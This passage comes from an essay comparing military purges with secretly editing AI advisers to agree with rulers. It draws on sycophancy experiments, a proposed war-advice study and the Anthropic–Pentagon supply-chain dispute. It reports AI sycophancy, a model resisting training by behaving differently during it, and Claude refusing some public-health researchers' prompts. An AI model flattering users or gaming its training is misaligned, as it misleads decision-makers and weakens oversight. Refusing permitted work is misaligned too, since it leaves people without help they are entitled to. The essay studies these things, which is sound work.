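### Edited models and frightened officers

Silence also spreads among human advisers. After Saddam rebuked Hamdani at the 1995 conference, the Iraqi air force abandoned its own pessimistic study, even though it was about aircraft and Hamdani's subject was light infantry. The officers drew a lesson from his humiliation because they could guess what Saddam didn't want to hear.

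Editing one AI adviser doesn't frighten others, but the edited model's tendency to agree can spread to subjects that a frightened officer would have no reason to lie about. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, models trained to be warmer also did worse on medical questions.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare human and AI sycophancy in general terms, without new data. They argue that a human flatterer has a motive, adjusts his flattery to his superior's character and is limited by his own position and knowledge. An AI system has no motive, and it tends to agree with all users on all topics. Human flattery also often has witnesses who may ridicule it, while a model's flattery usually has only one reader.

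A human adviser who usually goes along with the ruler can still judge when a correction matters, as Tariq Aziz did when he persuaded Saddam to tone down a speech in 2002. An AI adviser instructed to agree might or might not mention the same problem, depending on the wording of the question.

An edited model can keep its knowledge, while a silenced staff may eventually stop collecting bad news. Changing a model's instructions leaves its weights as they were, so anyone with access to an unedited copy can still consult it. Training may also leave much of the knowledge intact, since the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer kept most of their scores on standard tests. But removing a model's tendency to agree can have side effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that pruning the weights that support deference to users also made models less willing to accept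 corrections from reliable sources. Restoring the old version, as OpenAI did, avoids that problem.

### Whether agreeable advice makes decisions worse

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of how sycophantic advice affects people's choices. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults online and gave each one ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them for real money. The decisions included dividing savings between a safe account and shares, forecasting a company's earnings, and choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot or the altered one.

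Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who lean opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's choices typically vary). The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though in many the change was too small to be sure of. With the altered chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Researchers worry that a flattering adviser will push people further in the direction they already lean, and 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap.

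A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because a person's first leaning may be right. But on problems with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Although most of its arguments favoured their side, they probably heard something they would otherwise have overlooked. The altered chatbot reduced errors by less, although this difference was not always statistically clear. It also made people more certain of their choices, a worrying combination for a ruler.

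*A Rational Analysis* gives a reason to expect it. Suppose a ruler is 60 per cent sure that a neighbour will stay out of his war, but the neighbour intends to fight. Dispatches from its capital sound reassuring 70 per cent of the time if it means to stay out and 30 per cent of the time if it means to fight. If an AI adviser picks ten dispatches at random, the ruler will typically see three reassuring ones and seven alarming ones, and he should put the chance of neutrality at about 5 per cent. If it picks dispatches to match his belief, he will typically see seven reassuring ones and three alarming ones. If he thinks these were picked at random, he will put the chance at 98 per cent, although every dispatch is genuine. He has learned nothing about the neighbour's intentions, because he would have seen the same mixture whatever they were.

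Batista and Griffiths prove this for the general case. If many users each enter a hypothesis and the chatbot answers with evidence that fits it, the distribution of beliefs across all users stays the same on average, but each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they started with. This happens even to unbiased users if they mistakenly believe the evidence is a fair sample.

In a test of the idea, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. A chatbot then showed participants two more sequences, and they rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each round.

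| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed even numbers unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instruction on what to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident and rarely found the rule, much like those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guess. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instruction about which sequences to show, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. So the praise doesn't seem to have caused the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that flattery predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did. An owner who removes the compliments from his adviser's reports may therefore do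 little to improve them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal quarrels. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

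These results are consistent because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than an honest one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, Cheng and colleagues compared it with a franker one, and Batista and Griffiths compared it with evidence chosen without regard to the user's guess.

The kind of problem matters as well. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had the facts of each decision in front of them, so a chatbot could help by mentioning something they had missed. In the number puzzle, a sequence that fits the player's guess teaches him almost nothing, and he can get other sequences only from the chatbot. A ruler choosing a tax rate may have the facts in front of him too, but one who asks whether a neighbour will fight is more like the puzzle player, because he depends on his adviser to choose among reports he has no time to read.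 If he has already announced that the neighbour is weak, he also has his pride to defend, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm in decisions tied to a person's identity or ego.

It is less clear whether people seek out agreeable advisers. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the altered chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot about personal matters, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Most people may want agreement about their lives more than about their savings, or the ordinary chatbot in the savings experiment may already have been agreeable enough.

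Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, which is evidence against the idea that confidence keeps building with use. But they said they were more likely to act on its advice, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. A ruler who developed the same habit might consult his ministers less, even if he removed none of them.

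### An experiment on advice about war

None of these researchers tested leaders taking advice about war from an AI system that someone has told to agree with them, the situation *PLA Daily* has warned Chinese commanders about. None of the 30 decisions in the broadest experiment is about war. The researchers also didn't measure what share of warnings reaches the user. In the earlier war example, that share had to be above about 78 per cent for a trusting ruler to gain from his adviser.

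A suitable experiment would use serving officers and officials who have worked on real plans. Each would read about a fictional crisis, say whether they leaned towards attacking, and then spend an hour with a file of several hundred reports, too many to read in that time, before deciding. Each file would be written to support a known decision, and in half the crises attacking would be wrong. The organisers could then judge each decision by the evidence in the file, without simulating a war whose outcome might depend on luck.

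The organisers would randomly assign participants to five groups. One group would work alone, and another would have an unaltered AI adviser. Two would have an AI adviser instructed to support their leaning, but only one of these groups would know about the instruction. The last would have human staff who had just seen the organisers dismiss a colleague for objecting. The organisers would count how many of the reports against attacking reached each participant. They would also ask the altered advisers about an unrelated matter, such as ammunition stocks, to see whether the tendency to agree had spread.

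If participants who didn't know about the instruction attacked wrongly more often than those who worked alone, the edited adviser would have given false reassurance, as a silenced war council does. If the two groups did about equally well, the edit would only have deprived participants of honest advice. Comparing them with the group that had the frightened staff would show whether a purge does more damage than an edit.

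To detect a rise in wrongful attacks from 50 to 65 per cent between two groups, the organisers would need about 170 people in each of the five groups, or 850 in all. Few armies would lend that many senior officers, so most participants would probably be students at staff colleges. Giving each participant several crises would reduce the number needed. The comparison with the human staff would still understate the effect of a purge, because being dismissed from an exercise doesn't end someone's career.

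## Who notices the change, and who can refuse

A ruler who edits his AI adviser attracts much less attention than one who dismisses his generals, because no post falls vacant, nobody resigns, and foreign analysts have no departures to count. Whether anyone can refuse to help him depends largely on who runs the model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on what the American military could do with Claude, and the government cut the company off and used other suppliers. A ruler who holds his own copy of a model faces even fewer obstacles, because he needs only an obedient engineer.

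### How people find out about a purge

Purges are hard to hide. Researchers used news reports to identify 1,007 purges in authoritarian armies, and even Beck's resignation, which Hitler kept secret, was rumoured abroad within weeks. Witnesses and archives supply more detail, but often too late to affect events. Hossbach's minutes and Saddam's tapes came out only after both regimes had fallen.

Foreign governments also read dismissals as signals. Analysts guessed who runs three of China's theatre commands from the badges officers wore at a party meeting. In 1941, reports that Stalin's remaining officers were of poor quality encouraged the German staff to think the Red Army was weak. A visible purge can therefore make a ruler's enemies bolder, a risk he would avoid by secretly editing an AI adviser.

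The victims may strike back too, and fear of a coup probably deters some insecure rulers. But none of these checks stopped Stalin, Hitler, Saddam or Xi from removing the men they wanted gone. The German generals came closest to refusing together, in August 1938, but Brauchitsch never asked them to. So editing an AI adviser mostly avoids checks that didn't work well in these four cases. They may have worked better in cases we never hear about, where a ruler was too frightened to order a purge and so left no record of one.

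### Whether the staff would notice an edit

Most people who use an AI adviser can't see its instructions, so they have to judge from its answers whether someone has changed it. Users discovered the edit that kept Grok from naming Musk, and they noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but those chatbots had a huge public who could compare answers openly. A war staff might have forty users, who ask different questions and keep the answers secret.

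Suppose an honest adviser objects to 40 per cent of the plans a staff puts to it, and someone edits it so that it never objects. The original would approve six plans in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so an alert staff could become suspicious by about the sixth plan. If the edit only halves the rate of objection, to 20 per cent, the staff would need about 33 plans to have a good chance of telling the difference. At four major plans a year, that would take about eight years.

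They could find out much sooner by testing the adviser. A model will answer the same question a hundred times, and the staff can compare its answers with ones saved last year. The American military already does something like this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of Defense and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behaviour with baselines and with people's responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

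Such tests can catch a change that a supplier made. They are less useful when the ruler's own office ordered the change, because the office can tell the testers that the new answers are correct.

### The deer and the horse

People who notice a change may also be afraid to mention it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with a story from the end of China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, wanted to revolt but wasn't sure that the court would obey him. He brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept quiet, some called it a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and all the officials became terrified of him. The historian Sima Qian recorded the story about a century later, so it may have been embellished.

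Niu interprets Zhao Gao's claim that a deer was a horse as a public test of loyalty. Zhao Gao wasn't trying to convince anybody. An official who agreed with him showed that he would put obedience above what he could see, and everyone present later learned that officials who told the truth were punished.

Niu sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compares the chancellor to the reward model, the program that scores an AI's answers during this training. If raters prefer agreement, the AI learns to agree even with false claims, such as that a deer is a horse.

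The comparison with Zhao Gao explains why a model might agree with its user, but it leaves out the officials' fear. Zhao Gao punished honest officials to control the others, whereas most raters just like being right. The story fits deliberate edits to a model better. It also fits a minister who edits the ruler's adviser better than a ruler who edits his own, because Zhao Gao was deceiving the ruler he served.

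I think the emperor's mistake is the most useful part of the story. He noticed at once that something was wrong, but he checked by asking officials who were afraid of Zhao Gao. A ruler who doubts his AI adviser and consults a second system run by the same ministry would make the same mistake.

Niu adds two cases in which officials gained power without frightening anyone. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs who carried urgent documents came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor usually approved it because writing his own took much more effort. An AI adviser can both choose the documents and draft the decision. The ruler sees a finished draft and has no easy way to learn which reports the adviser left out.

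### Whether digitalised states hide their failures

Niu also looks for evidence that efficient, highly digital governments make failures harder to see. The data cover 80 country-years from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. For each country-year, Niu records whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, lists any AI failure. Niu measures digitalisation with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1.

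Within a country, a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database lists any incident the following year. The number of incidents per million people shows no clear change. Niu concludes that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them, so fewer recorded incidents do not necessarily mean a safer system.

The evidence for this is weak. With only ten countries, a 0.1 rise could plausibly have any effect from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1. The United Nations publishes the index every two years, so each country's eight annual readings come from about four surveys. A second method gives a clearer result, but it can use only the six countries where the database lists incidents in some years and none in others. Niu describes the result on incident numbers as covering only incidents that became visible, but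 that result uses all 80 country-years, including those with no incident.

The outcome is also a poor measure of what governments hide. The database isn't limited to governments' own systems, and Niu accepts that the data can't show whether a country has no entry because nothing went wrong or because problems went unreported. The sample has no autocracies, so we can learn very little from it about rulers who purge.

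Two scandals that Niu describes are better evidence that such failures can stay hidden. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials pursued families for debts. Australia's automated system, known as Robodebt, sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the debts were wrong. Both systems harmed people for a long time before the governments corrected them. But a parliamentary inquiry and a royal commission exposed these failures, and a dictator can prevent such investigations.

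### A supplier that refused the Pentagon

The best-documented refusal by a supplier concerned the uses of a model, not its advice. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

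On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk and stop the Department's partners from working with it. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

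The Department's stated reasons included a fear that the supplier, rather than the customer, would make unseen changes to the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might alter Claude's behaviour during a military operation, or that the model could contain hidden biases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could do so and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version.

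Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company. It held that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over a contract, and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the majority read this law as covering anyone who could make a product fail by manipulating it, whatever their motive. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

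The dispute is unresolved. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. On 20 November Michael still called Anthropic's products "definitely supply chain risks" in remarks to CNBC (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

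The Department still had other AI suppliers after Anthropic's refusal. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May the Department had cleared xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. So a supplier's refusal may cause little more than a delay if its competitors are willing.

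The designation may have made other suppliers wary of refusing the Department. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief). A purge has a similar effect on the officers who remain. The pressure hadn't silenced everyone in the industry, though, since employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

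There is a good argument on the other side. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, says a company shouldn't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An unelected supplier that can refuse a bad ruler can also refuse an elected government. I find this more persuasive for the use of weapons, where somebody accountable has to decide, than for advice, because a government still controls a war when its adviser is allowed to say the war will go badly.

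We don't know whether Anthropic would also have refused to make Claude more optimistic. That request might not have looked like a demand, since the company normally responds to feedback after the Department's tests. An official could report that the model's forecasts seemed too gloomy, and an engineer could correct them, without either thinking they had silenced anyone.

### Refusals by the model, and where it runs

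In 2025 Claude refused to answer some prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, who were using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington still accepted refusals of this kind as evidence that Claude was a risk. The designation therefore gives suppliers a reason to build models that refuse less.

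Users notice an open refusal immediately but may never notice that an adviser has left out a warning. A model could refuse an instruction to mislead its users, but it has little reason to object to an edit that calls British neutrality a settled assumption, because the edit looks like ordinary background. The only way it can refuse further training is to behave differently during it, and engineers could continue until it complied.

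A supplier's power to intervene depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, runs on partners' platforms. It records risk scores that Anthropic can't read, and it can't block anything. Anthropic also can't see the Department's prompts, so its two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but it couldn't have stopped the Department from breaking the old one.

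A ruler who holds the weights doesn't need the contract. His engineers can retrain the model as often as he likes, and some companies publish the weights of capable models, so he may never have to ask a supplier. But he depends on those engineers to tell him what they have changed. An outside company that hosts the model can refuse him, but it can also change the model without telling him.

### Purge and reconfiguration compared

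In the table, "documented" means records or measurements support the entry, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how governments and AI systems work.

| | Purge | Reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | At least 780 of 1,844 Soviet generals shot; none killed in Hitler's removals of 1938 (documented) | None from the edit itself (inferred) |
| Time | About a week for Hitler in 1938, about eighteen months for Stalin (documented) | Minutes to edit instructions (inferred); weeks for xAI to change many of Grok's answers (documented) |
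| Lost skill | At least 131 of the 153 most senior Soviet officers dead or in prison (documented) | Error rate 7.4 points higher in models trained to sound warmer (documented); probably less from a narrow edit to instructions (inferred) |
| Reversibility | At least 95 arrested Soviet generals returned to fight (documented); the dead could not | OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day (documented) |
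| Fear among others | Chinese officials withheld bad news after a regulator lost his post (documented, from unnamed sources) | Little among officials (inferred); suppliers may become more cautious (inferred) |
| Visible trace | Empty seats, trials, news reports, archives (documented) | Complaints from users of public chatbots (documented); perhaps only old files in a secret system (inferred) |
| Chance of refusal | Low, since the German generals did not resign with Beck (documented) | Anthropic refused a related demand and lost government work (documented); very low if the ruler holds the weights (inferred) |

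Most documented cases of reconfiguration come from commercial chatbots and laboratory experiments. There seems to be no documented case of a ruler's office editing an AI adviser to stop it disagreeing, perhaps because it hasn't happened, or because nobody outside the office would know.

### Whether a change that can be undone does less harm

Reversibility is the strongest reason to think an edit is less harmful than a purge. A ruler who realises that his AI adviser has become useless can restore it the same day, and he has lost very little.

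But someone has to know about a change to reverse it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o because users complained. Stalin was able to release Rokossovsky in 1940 and return him to the army because his absence was obvious and the prison had a record of him. An official who takes over a ministry may inherit an AI adviser that his predecessor edited three years earlier. He has never seen it disagree with the ministry's policy, so he may assume the policy is sound. The ministry may still have the old instructions, but he has no reason to look for them.

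In the earlier war example, silencing an adviser left the ruler 64 worse off if he took the silence for approval and 14 worse off if he knew it was not. A secret edit does the larger harm unless somebody finds and reverses it before he decides, while a purge does only the smaller harm if he understands that his remaining advisers are too frightened to warn him. The edit does less harm on average than that purge only if the chance of reversing it in time is above 78 per cent.

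If the ruler mistakes the frightened advisers' silence for agreement, his loss from the purge is also 64, and even a small chance of reversing the edit makes the edit less harmful than the purge. So the objection is right about rulers who don't understand what their purges have done, but wrong about those who do, unless someone is watching the adviser closely.

Time also matters. Restoring the instructions the day after an invasion starts gives the ruler honest advice about a war he could have avoided.

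Editing an AI adviser can leave a more exact record than a purge does. Once installed, a model's weights and instructions don't change by themselves, so anyone with a dated copy can check whether the version in use is the same. Nobody could compare a Soviet general's opinions before and after 1937 as precisely. But the person with the copies probably works for whoever made the edit. For this reason, there are proposals to have an outside company host the model, and to keep a log, open to outside inspection, of every change and of the documents the adviser leaves out.
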